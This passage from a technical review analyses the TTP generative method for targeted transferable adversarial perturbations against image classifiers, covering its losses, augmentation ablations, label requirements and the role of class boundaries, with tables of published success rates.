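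Soft labels are best known from distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that the probabilities of wrong classes contain useful information. For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but many times the probability it gives to "carrot". In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on hard labels and 74 when it also had to match a larger network's soft outputs. When they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation, the small network still learned what a 3 looks like, largely from how much other digits resembled one, and recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against that class.

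TTP can use only part of this information. In distillation, each image keeps its own soft label, so the small network learns which particular 2s look like 3s. TTP pairs source and target images at random, which averages the soft labels over the whole target class. The generator can learn that fire trucks in general look a little like garbage trucks, but the loss does not connect features of a source image with the details of a particular fire truck.

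A second limitation arises when the surrogate is very confident. Hinton and colleagues note that when a network gives one class almost all the probability, the other classes' probabilities are too close to zero to affect the cross-entropy much. They therefore divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax, which makes the small probabilities larger. They used a temperature of 20 in the test with 74 errors. The formula in the TTP paper has no temperature, so if the surrogate gives most target-class images a target probability near 1, the soft label a is close to a hard label. For example, if a gives the target class a probability of 0.99 and the perturbed image currently has 0.90, the gradient on the target logit is −0.09, compared with −0.10 for a hard label.

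The difference is larger for a less confident surrogate. With a hard label, the gradient on the target logit is always negative, so training keeps raising the target's probability towards 1, whereas with the soft label from the table the gradient reaches zero at 0.75 and then becomes positive. An output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a nearly perfect ordinary cross-entropy of 0.02, but its average distribution loss is 0.76, about five times the minimum of 0.147. The loss therefore stops rewarding a higher target probability once the surrogate is about as confident in the perturbed image as in a typical photograph of the class.

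It is unclear whether stopping there helps TTP's perturbations transfer. Zhao, Liu and Larson's per-image attack transferred better when it kept raising the target logit without limit, which suggests that extra confidence on the surrogate can help. But a generator that stops at a realistic level of confidence may be less likely to exploit quirks of one surrogate.

### What the other direction adds

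The first half of the loss, D(P′‖Q), has no counterpart in soft-label cross-entropy. The difference shows in the gradients. For a pair with outputs p and q, the gradients with respect to the perturbed image's k-th logit are

- pₖ − qₖ for D(Q‖P′), and
- pₖ (ln(pₖ/qₖ) − D(p‖q)) for D(P′‖Q).

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) shows more generally that the KL divergence is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels. The part that affects training depends on which of the two distributions can change. The cross-entropy part applies in D(Q‖P′), where the perturbed image's output comes second. In D(P′‖Q), where it comes first, the gradient acts like that of a weighted squared error on the differences between logits. The weights are the probabilities the surrogate assigns to the perturbed image, so a class with almost no probability has little effect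 on the gradient.

This makes D(P′‖Q) weak at the start of training. Suppose the surrogate still classifies the perturbed image as a goose, with probabilities of 0.01 for fire truck, 0.98 for goose and 0.01 for cannon, while its probabilities for the paired photograph are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient on the fire truck logit is −0.89 from D(Q‖P′) but only −0.07 from D(P′‖Q). At this stage, the generator in effect learns from soft-label cross-entropy alone.

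Once the surrogate classifies the perturbed image as a fire truck with high probability, D(P′‖Q) can give the larger gradient instead. Suppose the perturbed image now has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while the photograph has 0.9499, 0.05 and 0.0001. The only large relative difference is in "cannon", at 0.05 against 0.0001. The gradient on the cannon logit is 0.05 from D(Q‖P′) and 0.30 from D(P′‖Q), so D(P′‖Q) pushes "cannon" down about six times as hard. Because D(P′‖Q) depends on ratios, it can use some of the small probabilities that cross-entropy neglects, but only for classes to which the surrogate still gives a noticeable probability on the perturbed image. It would likely remove remaining traces of the source class, such as a 5% chance of "goose", more thoroughly than cross-entropy with the soft label would.

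With an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, the distribution loss is thus closely related to the cross-entropy that GAP uses. Both work on the same 1,000 class probabilities, but TTP replaces the hard label with an average of real outputs and adds a second term that is sensitive to ratios. Naseer and colleagues report better transfer with their loss than with GAP's or CDA's. Because both of those use a hard target label, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the soft label from that of the second term. Training one generator with soft-label cross-entropy against a, and another with both mean vectors but no pairing, would show how much each change contributes.

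## The augmentation and neighbourhood-similarity losses

On its own, the distribution loss is lowest when the surrogate gives every perturbed photograph the same output. TTP combines it with two other losses. The augmentation loss applies the same comparison to altered copies of the source images, and the neighbourhood-similarity loss measures how similar the images in a batch are to each other.

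### Perturbing altered copies

Naseer and colleagues alter the copies of the source images with a random rotation, crop and resize, horizontal flip, colour jitter or conversion to greyscale. Colour jitter changes properties such as hue, contrast and brightness at random. The generator perturbs each copy afresh, within ε of the copy itself. The loss is

Lᵃᵘᵍ = D(P̃′‖Q) + D(Q‖P̃′),

where P̃′ stands for the perturbed copies and Q, as before, for the target-class images. The attacker does not alter the target-class images, so the surrogate's output for a rotated goose has to resemble its output for an ordinary photograph of a fire truck.

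The formula does not compare a perturbed photograph with the perturbed version of its altered copy. Adding this loss to the distribution loss is the same as doubling the distribution loss and training on a source set in which half the images are altered. The best output on average is the same for both halves because it depends only on the target-class images.

Per-image attacks use augmentation differently. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023), in *The Ultimate Combo*, tested 46 augmentations in such attacks. At every step, the attacker alters the already perturbed image in several ways, passes all the versions through the surrogate and averages the gradients, so a single perturbation has to keep working when the image is converted to greyscale or turned on its side.

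TTP does not alter the image between the generator and the surrogate. If a photograph is converted to greyscale before the generator receives it, the generator can still add red, up to the budget. It can also add an upright fire truck pattern to a rotated goose. The loss therefore trains the generator to handle altered inputs, but does not require its perturbations to still work if the image is altered after they are added.

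The training script in the TTP code repository, *train.py*, makes two copies of each source image, one rotated and one with other random changes. It perturbs all three images and sums their divergences from the target-class images, so each source image provides three training examples per step.

### Comparing similarities within a batch

The neighbourhood-similarity loss uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Let uᵢ be the surrogate's raw output for the i-th perturbed image, ũⱼ its output for the j-th perturbed copy, and vᵢ its output for the i-th target-class image. The loss starts from two tables of similarities,

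Sᵢⱼ = cos(uᵢ, ũⱼ) and Tᵢⱼ = cos(vᵢ, vⱼ).

The first table compares every perturbed image with every perturbed copy, including its own. The second compares the target-class images with one another, so each entry on its diagonal compares an image with itself and equals 1. Softmax then turns each row of S into probabilities sᵢⱼ and each row of T into probabilities tᵢⱼ. The loss is the two-way KL divergence between the two tables, summed over all rows:

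Lˢⁱᵐ = Σᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ ln(tᵢⱼ/sᵢⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ ln(sᵢⱼ/tᵢⱼ).

For example, in a batch of two, the target-class images might have a similarity of 0.8, and each perturbed image might have a similarity of 0.9 with its own copy and 0.1 with the other copy.

| | Similarities | After softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Target-class images, row 1 | 1, 0.8 | 0.550, 0.450 |
| Target-class images, row 2 | 0.8, 1 | 0.450, 0.550 |
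| Perturbed images, row 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.690, 0.310 |
| Perturbed images, row 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.310, 0.690 |

With two entries per row, each row's two-way divergence is the difference in probability times the difference between the two similarity gaps. The gap is 0.8 for the perturbed images and 0.2 for the target-class images, so each row contributes 0.140 × 0.6 = 0.084, and the loss is about 0.17. Training can lower the loss by making the two perturbed images more alike, until their gap shrinks to 0.2.

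The loss depends only on the gaps between similarities in a row, because adding a constant to the whole row doesn't change its softmax. If the perturbed images had similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, their gap would also be 0.2 and the loss would be zero, although their outputs would be much more scattered than those of the target class.

Naseer and colleagues introduce this loss to match the local structure of the target class. However, because source and target images are paired at random, all the off-diagonal entries of the target table have the same average over many steps. The generator can therefore learn how much more similar a perturbed image should be to its own copy than to the other copies, but not that red fire trucks form one group and yellow ones another.

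The loss also does little to prevent the generator from producing the same output for every image. If it does, all the similarities are 1, the rows become (0.5, 0.5), and the loss in the example is only 0.02. In the earlier example with two fire truck photographs, identical outputs had a distribution loss 0.155 lower than realistically varied ones, so a penalty of 0.02 would not outweigh the reduction.

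The signal is weak because all similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the largest probability in a row can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. In a batch of 20, even if an image had a similarity of 1 to its own copy and −1 to all the others, its copy's probability would be only 28%. TTP's formula has no temperature. Dividing the similarities by a temperature below 1 before the softmax would sharpen the rows. A temperature of 0.1 would raise the loss in the batch of two from 0.17 to 1.43.

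### The total loss

The generator minimises the plain sum

L + Lᵃᵘᵍ + Lˢⁱᵐ,

with no weights to balance the terms. The first two terms are averages over the batch and the third is a sum over its rows, which gives the third more influence than it would have as an average.

*train.py* computes the third term differently, and the result is far smaller. The script averages over the rows, and it also uses the wrong divisor. Each dot product should be divided by the product of its own two vectors' lengths, but the script divides them all by one number, the sum of the products of paired lengths across the batch. If all the vectors are about equally long, each entry is the cosine similarity divided by the batch size, which is 20 by default.

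If the worked example is extended to 20 images, with similarities of 1 and 0.8 for the target class and 0.9 and 0.1 for the perturbed images, the printed formula gives a loss of 0.53. The script's calculation gives about 0.00004 for each of its two altered copies. A term this small can hardly influence training when the distribution loss may stay above 0.1 even at its minimum. Adam does not compensate, because it scales the gradient of the total loss and not of each term separately.

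The script may not have produced the published results. Its default learning rate, for instance, is 0.0002, while the paper gives 0.0001. But the neighbourhood-similarity loss contributes almost nothing when TTP generators are trained with this script.

### What each component added

Naseer and colleagues ran an ablation, a series of runs that differ by one component of the method. They trained generators against ResNet50 and tested them on a VGG16 trained on stylised images, which is harder to fool than an ordinary VGG16. The test covered the usual ten target classes at ε = 16.

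With only the distribution loss, the target success rate was more than double that of GAP or CDA. Adding the blur raised it further, the augmentation loss then raised it substantially, and the neighbourhood-similarity loss raised it again. In the same test, TTP beat GAP and CDA after only one epoch of training.

The ablation adds the components one after another, so each gain may depend on the components already present. It does not show, for example, what augmentation would do for a generator trained with cross-entropy.

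A separate comparison gives success rates for each target class with and without augmentation. The surrogate is again ResNet50.

| Target class | VGG16, without | VGG16, with | Stylised VGG16, without | Stylised VGG16, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | 56.5% | 56.7% | 1.61% | 1.30% |
| Goose | 80.9% | 84.1% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Bulldog | 49.0% | 63.7% | 0.50% | 11.6% |
| Hippopotamus | 43.9% | 94.9% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
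| Cannon | 61.9% | 79.5% | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Fire truck | 82.9% | 91.5% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Model T | 56.5% | 76.5% | 5.8% | 20.5% |
| Parachute | 89.4% | 89.8% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Snowmobile | 41.3% | 70.4% | 6.2% | 35.4% |
| Street sign | 72.9% | 80.8% | 19.2% | 30.9% |
| Average | 63.5% | 78.8% | 17.8% | 30.3% |

Augmentation gives an average gain of 15.3 points on the ordinary VGG16 and 12.5 on the stylised one, but the gain varies widely between target classes. On the ordinary VGG16, hippopotamus accounts for a third of the total gain, and adding snowmobile brings the share to just over half. Grey owl and parachute hardly changed. The paper says that augmentation helps for every target, but both of these classes did slightly worse with it on the stylised VGG16.

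With almost 50,000 test photographs per class, chance in the choice of photographs cannot explain differences this large. Chance in training might explain some of them, because two generators trained from different random starting weights can transfer differently. The table gives only one figure per class, with no spread over repeated runs, and the hippopotamus generator trained without augmentation may have been poor by chance. The average over ten classes is less affected by this kind of variation.

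The table also may not isolate the effect of the augmentation loss. The neighbourhood-similarity loss needs the altered copies, so the generators trained without augmentation cannot have used it in its published form. If the other generators were trained with the complete method, the 15.3 points are the combined effect of both losses.

A generator trained with altered copies also processes at least twice as many images per epoch as one trained without them. A control run with the same number of unaltered images would show whether the alterations matter or only the extra examples do, but Naseer and colleagues don't report one.

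### A baseline trained with cross-entropy

Results from the M3D paper suggest that TTP's three losses account for less of its lead over earlier generators than the ablation implies. For their own ablation, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple generator against one frozen ResNet50, using the same network design, blur and bounding formula as TTP. They describe an ordinary cross-entropy attack loss and mention neither altered copies nor a neighbourhood-similarity loss. The table compares this generator's success rates with those of the other generators trained against ResNet50.

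| Victim | GAP | CDA | Cross-entropy baseline | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 58.47% | 64.58% | 71.26% | 78.15% |
| DenseNet121 | 71.72% | 73.57% | 81.73% | 81.64% |
| ResNet152 | 64.89% | 70.30% | 78.36% | 80.56% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 61.82% | 69.27% | 78.88% | 78.25% |
| ResNet50 trained on stylised images | 12.96% | 9.21% | 24.18% | 30.17% |

The baseline matches TTP on DenseNet121 and WideResNet-50-2 and comes within about two points of it on ResNet152. TTP leads by six to seven points on VGG19 and the stylised ResNet50. Averaged over the five victim models, the baseline closes about three quarters of the gap between CDA and TTP.

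On the stylised ResNet50, the baseline's success rate is almost twice GAP's and more than twice CDA's. Naseer and colleagues found a similar doubling on the stylised VGG16 and attributed it to the distribution loss, but the baseline was trained with cross-entropy. The blur may explain the baseline's result, or other details of training may, such as its learning rate, which was twice TTP's. The two teams trained their generators separately, so differences of a point or two mean little.

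The cross-entropy baseline is hard to reconcile with the large effect of augmentation in the per-class table. TTP lost 15 points on VGG16 without augmentation, but the cross-entropy generator, apparently also trained without it, was only 7 points behind the complete TTP on the closely related VGG19. Augmentation may help the distribution loss more than it would help cross-entropy, or the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. A cross-entropy generator trained with augmentation would help to settle this, but neither paper includes one.

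Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit both of TTP's additional losses in their 2026 benchmark. TTP does best on victims with architectures similar to the surrogate's, which they take as support for the neighbourhood-similarity loss. But M3D shows the same pattern without that loss. Its success rate fell from 89.2% on VGG-16 to 32.5% on ViT, which uses attention instead of convolution, while TTP's fell from 71.8% to 8.0%. The benchmark tests only complete methods, so it cannot show what either loss contributes.

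### Why augmentation might improve transfer

Naseer and colleagues view TTP as adding features of the target class to the source image. An unseen model may process these features differently from the surrogate, and some may be lost as they pass through its layers. They argue that training on altered images leads the generator to add features that withstand these differences.

The argument extends from changes to the input, such as rotation, to changes in the computation applied to it, such as a different architecture. A feature that withstands rotation might also withstand a change of model, for instance because large, simple shapes survive both changes better than fine detail does. But the per-class results show only that transfer improved, not which features the generator learned, so they do not test whether this happens.

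Another difficulty with this explanation is that TTP alters the photograph before perturbing it. The explanation would suit a per-image attack, in which the perturbation itself has to withstand the alteration. TTP's generator could instead produce a new, equally fragile pattern for each altered photograph. It might still learn sturdier patterns indirectly. A pattern that works on upright, rotated, colourful and grey photographs alike depends less on the photograph beneath it, and may be easier to learn than a separate pattern for each case.

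Yun and colleagues offer another explanation for per-image attacks, based on smoother gradients. A surrogate's gradient can change sharply between neighbouring images because of quirks in that model. Averaging the gradient over altered versions of an image evens out these changes, so the attack follows directions that other models are more likely to share. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, they prove that the averaged gradient changes at a rate of at most √(2/π) (about 0.8) times the steepest slope of the loss. They extend the proof to other smoothly distributed noise, but cannot show that alterations such as greyscale meet its conditions.

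Their measurements partly support the idea. Attacks whose gradients changed less from one step to the next generally transferred better. But the attack with added Gaussian noise had the most consistent gradients and still transferred slightly worse than one of their combinations of alterations, so smoothness cannot be the whole explanation.

Something similar may happen in TTP, where each update to the generator averages over more varied images when the batch includes altered copies. The parallel is loose because the updates change the generator's weights rather than a single image, and each copy has its own perturbation. An attacker could separate the explanations by training three more generators. The first would be trained with an equal number of new photographs in place of the altered copies, to test the effect of extra examples. The second would be trained on images altered after perturbation,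 to test whether robustness to alteration helps. The third would be trained on images with Gaussian noise added after perturbation, to test the effect of smoothing.

It would also be useful to test the five alterations separately, since TTP's comparison switches them on or off together. The choice of alteration mattered a great deal in the untargeted per-image attacks of Yun and colleagues. They started with an attack that already resized, shifted and darkened the image at each step. Its perturbations, made on Inception-v3, fooled other models 81.8% of the time. Adding greyscale versions raised this to 87.0% and colour jitter to 85.9%, while pasting in part of another image lowered it to 54.0%.

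How the alterations were combined mattered even more. With the same set of alterations, the average was 88.9% when each one produced its own version of the image, but 26.1% when they were applied one after another, probably because stacking them damaged the images. Inception-v3 correctly classified only 21.0% of unperturbed photographs after the stacked alterations, compared with 82.4% when each alteration was applied alone. The rotated copy in *train.py* avoids some of this damage because the script keeps rotation separate from the other changes.

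## Which labels the method needs and which it does without

None of TTP's three losses uses a class label. Naseer and colleagues say the method does not depend on the labels of source or target images, and count this as an advantage over GAP and CDA, whose losses need a surrogate with a classification layer. But an attack may still depend on labels used to train the surrogate, select the source images or collect the target-class images. The victim model's classes also have to include the target.

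### The surrogate

In most of the TTP experiments, the surrogate is a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. TTP then uses the classifier's logits, one for each labelled class, as the features to match, so the generator learns from those labels indirectly.

To test TTP without them, Naseer and colleagues used features from MoCo (momentum contrast), a method for training a network on unlabelled images. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, take two random views of each photograph, such as two crops with altered colours. One encoder turns the first view into a vector q of 128 numbers, and a second encoder turns the other view into a vector k₊. Training makes q similar to k₊ and dissimilar to the vectors of other photographs by minimising

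−ln [exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)],

where the sum covers k₊ and the vectors of the other photographs. All vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. This is ordinary cross-entropy, except that the "correct class" is the other view of the same photograph. If q has a similarity of 0.5 to its match and of 0.4 and 0.3 to two other photographs, the temperature τ = 0.07 gives the match a probability of 0.77. Without the temperature, it would be only 0.37.

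The vectors of other photographs come from a queue of earlier batches, so each comparison can cover far more images than fit into one batch. These vectors are comparable only if the second encoder, which produces them, changes slowly. At each step, each of its weights therefore becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the matching weight in the first encoder.

Naseer and colleagues trained TTP generators on MoCo features and tested them on the usual ten target classes at ε = 16. These generators reached higher target success rates than GAP and CDA generators trained against supervised classifiers. The paper reports the result in a chart and does not give the size of the difference in the text.

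Targeted transfer therefore doesn't require a surrogate with a classification layer. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the surrogate's labels help, because GAP and CDA also lacked TTP's blur, altered copies and target-class images. The cross-entropy baseline in the M3D paper, which had the blur and a labelled surrogate, also beat GAP and CDA. Comparing TTP trained on MoCo with TTP trained on a labelled network of the same architecture would show how much transfer is lost without the labels.

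TTP's losses may also behave differently on MoCo features. If the surrogate outputs MoCo's 128-entry vector of length 1, a typical entry is only about 0.09, and softmax gives all the entries nearly the same probability. The distribution loss is then roughly the squared distance between two vectors divided by 128, so it is at most a few hundredths. The neighbourhood-similarity loss, which was 0.53 in the earlier example with 20 images, could easily outweigh it.

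Even a surrogate trained without labels can benefit from earlier labelling. He and colleagues trained one version of MoCo on ImageNet without using its class labels, but they note that the dataset is well balanced between classes and mostly shows iconic views of objects. Naseer and colleagues presumably used this version. A stricter test would use the version trained on 940 million Instagram images. These are much less curated, although they come from about 1,500 hashtags related to ImageNet's categories.

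More recently, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between such encoders, using a generator trained to bring an encoder's features for any image close to its features for one chosen picture. With an improved MoCo as the surrogate, the success rate on eight encoders trained by other methods averaged 79% and ranged from 43% to 99%. It was 94% on SupCon, one of the eight, which learns from labels. Transfer was less reliable from SwAV, another method that needs no labels, and rates on the other encoders ranged from 4% to 93%. These tests are much easier than TTP's, because all the encoders used the same architecture and the same small CIFAR-10 images, and random guessing among ten classes already gives 10%.

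### The source images

Like other targeted generators, TTP does not use the labels of its source images. The only label in GAP's targeted loss is the target class, and Fang and colleagues fine-tune their generators with cross-entropy on unlabelled source images. Naseer and colleagues did use labels to exclude target-class photographs from the test set, but only to measure success properly.

The source images don't have to be photographs. Naseer and colleagues also trained generators on paintings and used them to perturb ImageNet photographs at ε = 16. The table compares the target success rates of these generators with those of generators trained on photographs.

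| Surrogate | Victim | Paintings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | DenseNet121 | 45.53% | 45.77% |
| VGG19 | ResNet50 | 42.90% | 45.87% |
| VGG19 | ResNet152 | 26.72% | 27.18% |
| VGG19 | WideResNet-50-2 | 31.00% | 32.63% |
| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 57.91% | 58.90% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 71.35% | 68.72% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | 55.57% | 57.11% |
| DenseNet121 | WideResNet-50-2 | 53.45% | 56.80% |
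| ResNet50 | VGG19 | 73.09% | 78.15% |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 84.76% | 81.64% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet152 | 76.27% | 80.56% |
| ResNet50 | WideResNet-50-2 | 75.92% | 78.25% |

Paintings average 57.9% over the twelve pairs, and photographs average 59.3%. Paintings do better on only two pairs, DenseNet121 to ResNet50 and ResNet50 to DenseNet121. They also do better on those two pairs in the smaller test with 450 photographs per target.

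Changing the source images reduced TTP's performance much less than C-GSP's, which fell by almost 20 points when Yang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with comics. The difference may be because comics are less like photographs than paintings are. TTP also had an advantage in this test because its target-class images were still ImageNet photographs.

### The target-class images

In the TTP paper, the attacker selects 1,300 images for each target from ImageNet's training set by their shared label. The paper describes these images as coming "without their original labels", but deleting the label after selection removes no information, since the attacker still knows that every image shows, for example, a fire truck.

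TTP's formulas therefore use no labels, as claimed, but its training data still depends on them. With an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, TTP needs more labelled data than GAP. Both rely on the million labels used to train the classifier, but GAP then needs only the position of "fire truck" in the list of outputs, while TTP also needs a collection of fire truck images. The MoCo experiment shows that TTP can do without the million labels, but the attacker still needs the collection, which becomes the only way to specify the target.

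The method still needs far less labelling, because someone only has to decide whether each of 1,300 images shows a fire truck, instead of sorting 1.28 million images into 1,000 classes. This matters most for a target that no public classifier covers. For ImageNet's own classes, an attacker can download a classifier trained on labelled images for free.

A much smaller collection might be enough. When the surrogate is a classifier, the average distribution loss depends only on two mean vectors, which an attacker could probably estimate from far fewer than 1,300 images. Lei and colleagues used a single picture. When they repeated the attack with nine other pictures, the average success rate over three datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, although the victims in this test used the same encoder as the attacker.

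TTP and FDA, the per-image attack on intermediate layers, need much the same labelling for each target. Naseer and colleagues criticise FDA for needing a labelled dataset to train a small classifier for each target. That classifier only has to tell target-class images from others, so TTP's 1,300 target-class images and 50,000 random source images would be enough to train one.

Fang and colleagues object that TTP doesn't apply when the source dataset has no images of the target class. The paintings experiment shows that these images can come from a different dataset, so the attacker only has to find them somewhere. Fang and colleagues' text-guided generator needs no target-class images, but it relies on other human annotation, because CLIP was trained on captions and the surrogate on class labels.

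### The victim's classes

The victims in TTP's main comparison are ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 classes as the labelled surrogates. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, call this a data leak, because both the target-class images and the surrogate's training images come from the victim's dataset. TTP uses 1,300 images per target, not all the images in the dataset as they write, but their criticism otherwise holds, even for generators trained on paintings. Using a MoCo surrogate trained on ImageNet doesn't avoid the leak either, because its training images are the same photographs.

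Success rates are much lower without this overlap. Gonçalves and colleagues' method, CD-MTA, gives the generator a picture of the target class along with the image to perturb. They trained it on ImageNet and tested it on classifiers for bird species, aircraft and cars. With a ResNet50 surrogate, its success rate was 8% to 11% on birds, 10% to 21% on aircraft and 9% to 17% on cars. Guessing among the 200 bird species would give 0.5%, which is about what Fang and colleagues' generator achieved. On CIFAR-10, CD-MTA's 11.8% was hardly better than guessing. These figures don't predict how TTP would do, because CD-MTA has to handle classes that were absent from its training data, while an attacker using TTP would train a generator for each new class.

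Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, who also developed FDA, studied this problem using per-image attacks in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...* (2021). The attacker first runs ordinary images from each of the surrogate's classes through the victim and records the labels it returns. If the victim classifies many lizards as snakes, "lizard" can serve as a proxy for "snake". The attacker then perturbs an image towards "lizard" on the surrogate and hopes the victim will classify it as "snake".

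For two of their tests, Inkawhich and colleagues built 30 broad classes from five ImageNet classes each, then trained the surrogates on 15 and the victims on the other 15. In the easier split, both groups included dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder split, the surrogates' classes included all the dogs and the victims' included all the cats. A third test used surrogates trained on ImageNet and victims trained on Places365, a 365-class scene dataset.

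They compared a ten-step cross-entropy attack with a multi-layer version of FDA that also pushes the features away from those of the clean image. Both attacks used ε = 16, with two surrogates at once for the ImageNet splits and three for Places365. The table gives average target success rates for some of the pairs.

| Test | Victim's class | Proxy class | Cross-entropy | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
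| Easier split | Dog | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Easier split | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Easier split | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Harder split | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Harder split | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Harder split | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| Places365 | Deep ocean | Coral reef | 3.0% | 37.3% |
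| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 0.1% | 6.6% |

Targeted transfer is possible without a shared class, but it depends heavily on the pair of classes. Inkawhich and colleagues tested only pairs with a strong link in the victim's answers, and several still failed. On Places365, FDA averaged 44% for the eight targets that also exist in ImageNet and 26% for the twelve that don't. The low cross-entropy figures are weak evidence about that loss in general, because short attacks of this kind hardly transfer even when the classes match.

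The attacker in this study needs images for each of the surrogate's classes and some of the victim model's predictions, but not the victim's training data. Inkawhich and colleagues assume the attacker can make a small number of queries that return only a label, but for Places365 they ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through a Places365 model. An attacker might manage with fewer queries or none, because most of the links between surrogate and victim classes are intuitive and hardly change with the victim's architecture. Someone who knows the victim's list of classes could guess that the surrogate's tent class would work for targeting the victim's campsite class.

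More queries can also strengthen the attack itself. When monkeys were the proxy for weasel-like animals, FDA alone succeeded on 24% of images. Adding 1,000 queries per image raised this to 81%, compared with 30% for an attack that used only queries.

TTP might not need a proxy class. An attacker could collect photographs of campsites, pass them through an ImageNet classifier and train the generator to match the outputs, which would probably spread over "mountain tent" and several other classes. Target-class images would be especially useful here, because cross-entropy with a hard label cannot represent such a mixture. Naseer and colleagues chose all their targets from ImageNet's classes, so they did not test this use of TTP.

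## Are class boundaries what stops targeted transfer?

For Naseer and colleagues, working without a classification layer is more than a convenience. They believe that earlier targeted attacks transfer poorly because they rely on class boundaries. A class boundary is the set of images for which a classifier's two highest logits are equal, so that a tiny change decides the label. The argument of Naseer and colleagues has four steps:

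1. Earlier targeted attacks, including GAP and CDA, follow the surrogate's class boundaries.
2. Class boundaries differ from one model to another.
3. The overall distribution of the target class differs less between models.
4. An attack that matches this distribution therefore transfers better.

The third step of the argument is implicit. M3D challenges the argument most directly, because it specifies the target with ordinary cross-entropy and still transfers much better than TTP.

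### Does TTP avoid class boundaries?

When the surrogate is an ImageNet classifier, TTP does not seem to use less boundary information than GAP. GAP's loss and TTP's distribution and augmentation losses depend only on the differences between the same 1,000 logits. These differences determine the class boundaries. For example, an image on the boundary between "goose" and "fire truck" has equal logits for those two classes. TTP's neighbourhood-similarity loss compares the raw logits, which contain the same differences.

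Cross-entropy also keeps pushing the image further into the fire truck region after it crosses the boundary, even past the confidence at which TTP's distribution loss is lowest. Only the generators trained on MoCo features had no class boundaries to follow, and their lead over GAP and CDA may come from the blur and the altered copies.

### How much do boundaries differ?

Naseer and colleagues cite *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that adversarial directions vary between models. That study found that three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had gradients almost at right angles to each other for the same image.

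Models with different gradients can still have similar boundaries. Liu and colleagues also changed a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one chosen at random, and mapped the label that each model gave to every combination. The boundaries around the correct label lined up closely across all five models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between different models' boundaries and found them close in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones.

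*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that if two models have similar boundaries, they should give the same labels, and targeted attacks should transfer about as well as untargeted ones. The map of the anemone fish suggests why they don't. An untargeted attack only has to cross the boundary around the true class, which the models largely share. A targeted attack has to reach one particular region beyond it, and far from the original photograph even the three ResNets gave different labels. Across the whole map, no model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so almost all targets were out of reach in those two directions. The map covers only one photograph, but the explanation fits the large gap between untargeted and targeted success rates.

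Class boundaries can differ even between models with the same architecture. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that ResNets from separate training runs disagreed substantially on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. They disagreed more on images that a model misclassified, but they also disagreed on some that it classified correctly. Naseer and colleagues are therefore probably right that boundaries differ in ways that matter for targeted attacks.

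An attack that uses those boundaries can still transfer if it is optimised against several models. Liu and colleagues optimised each image to minimise the cross-entropy of the target probability averaged over four of their five models, then tested it on the fifth. The target success rate was 11% on GoogLeNet, 24% on VGG-16 and 38% to 46% on the ResNets. Attacks optimised against a single model had reached at most 4%.

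The test used only 100 images and larger perturbations than TTP's. The root-mean-square change was about 30 for the four-model attacks and 23 for the single-model ones, while TTP's usual budget caps it at 16. But larger perturbations did not help the single-model attacks. When Liu and colleagues mapped the labels around one target, the regions of the four attacked models lined up, and the fifth model had a smaller region with nearly the same centre. The target regions evidently overlap, and an attack on several models is more likely to end in the part they share.

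### Is the target class more stable between models?

Naseer and colleagues do not measure whether the target class's distribution is more stable than its boundaries. Gao, Qi and colleagues provide the closest evidence in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*. They trained three networks on 200 points from two overlapping clusters, one for each class, and the networks' outputs agreed most where a class's points were densest.

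They also prove a bound on the difference between two models' average outputs near a training image. The bound tightens as more images of the same class lie nearby. However, it assumes that the models roughly agree on those nearby images, and it weakens as the number of dimensions grows. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 dimensions, so we can infer little from the proof about how closely real classifiers agree.

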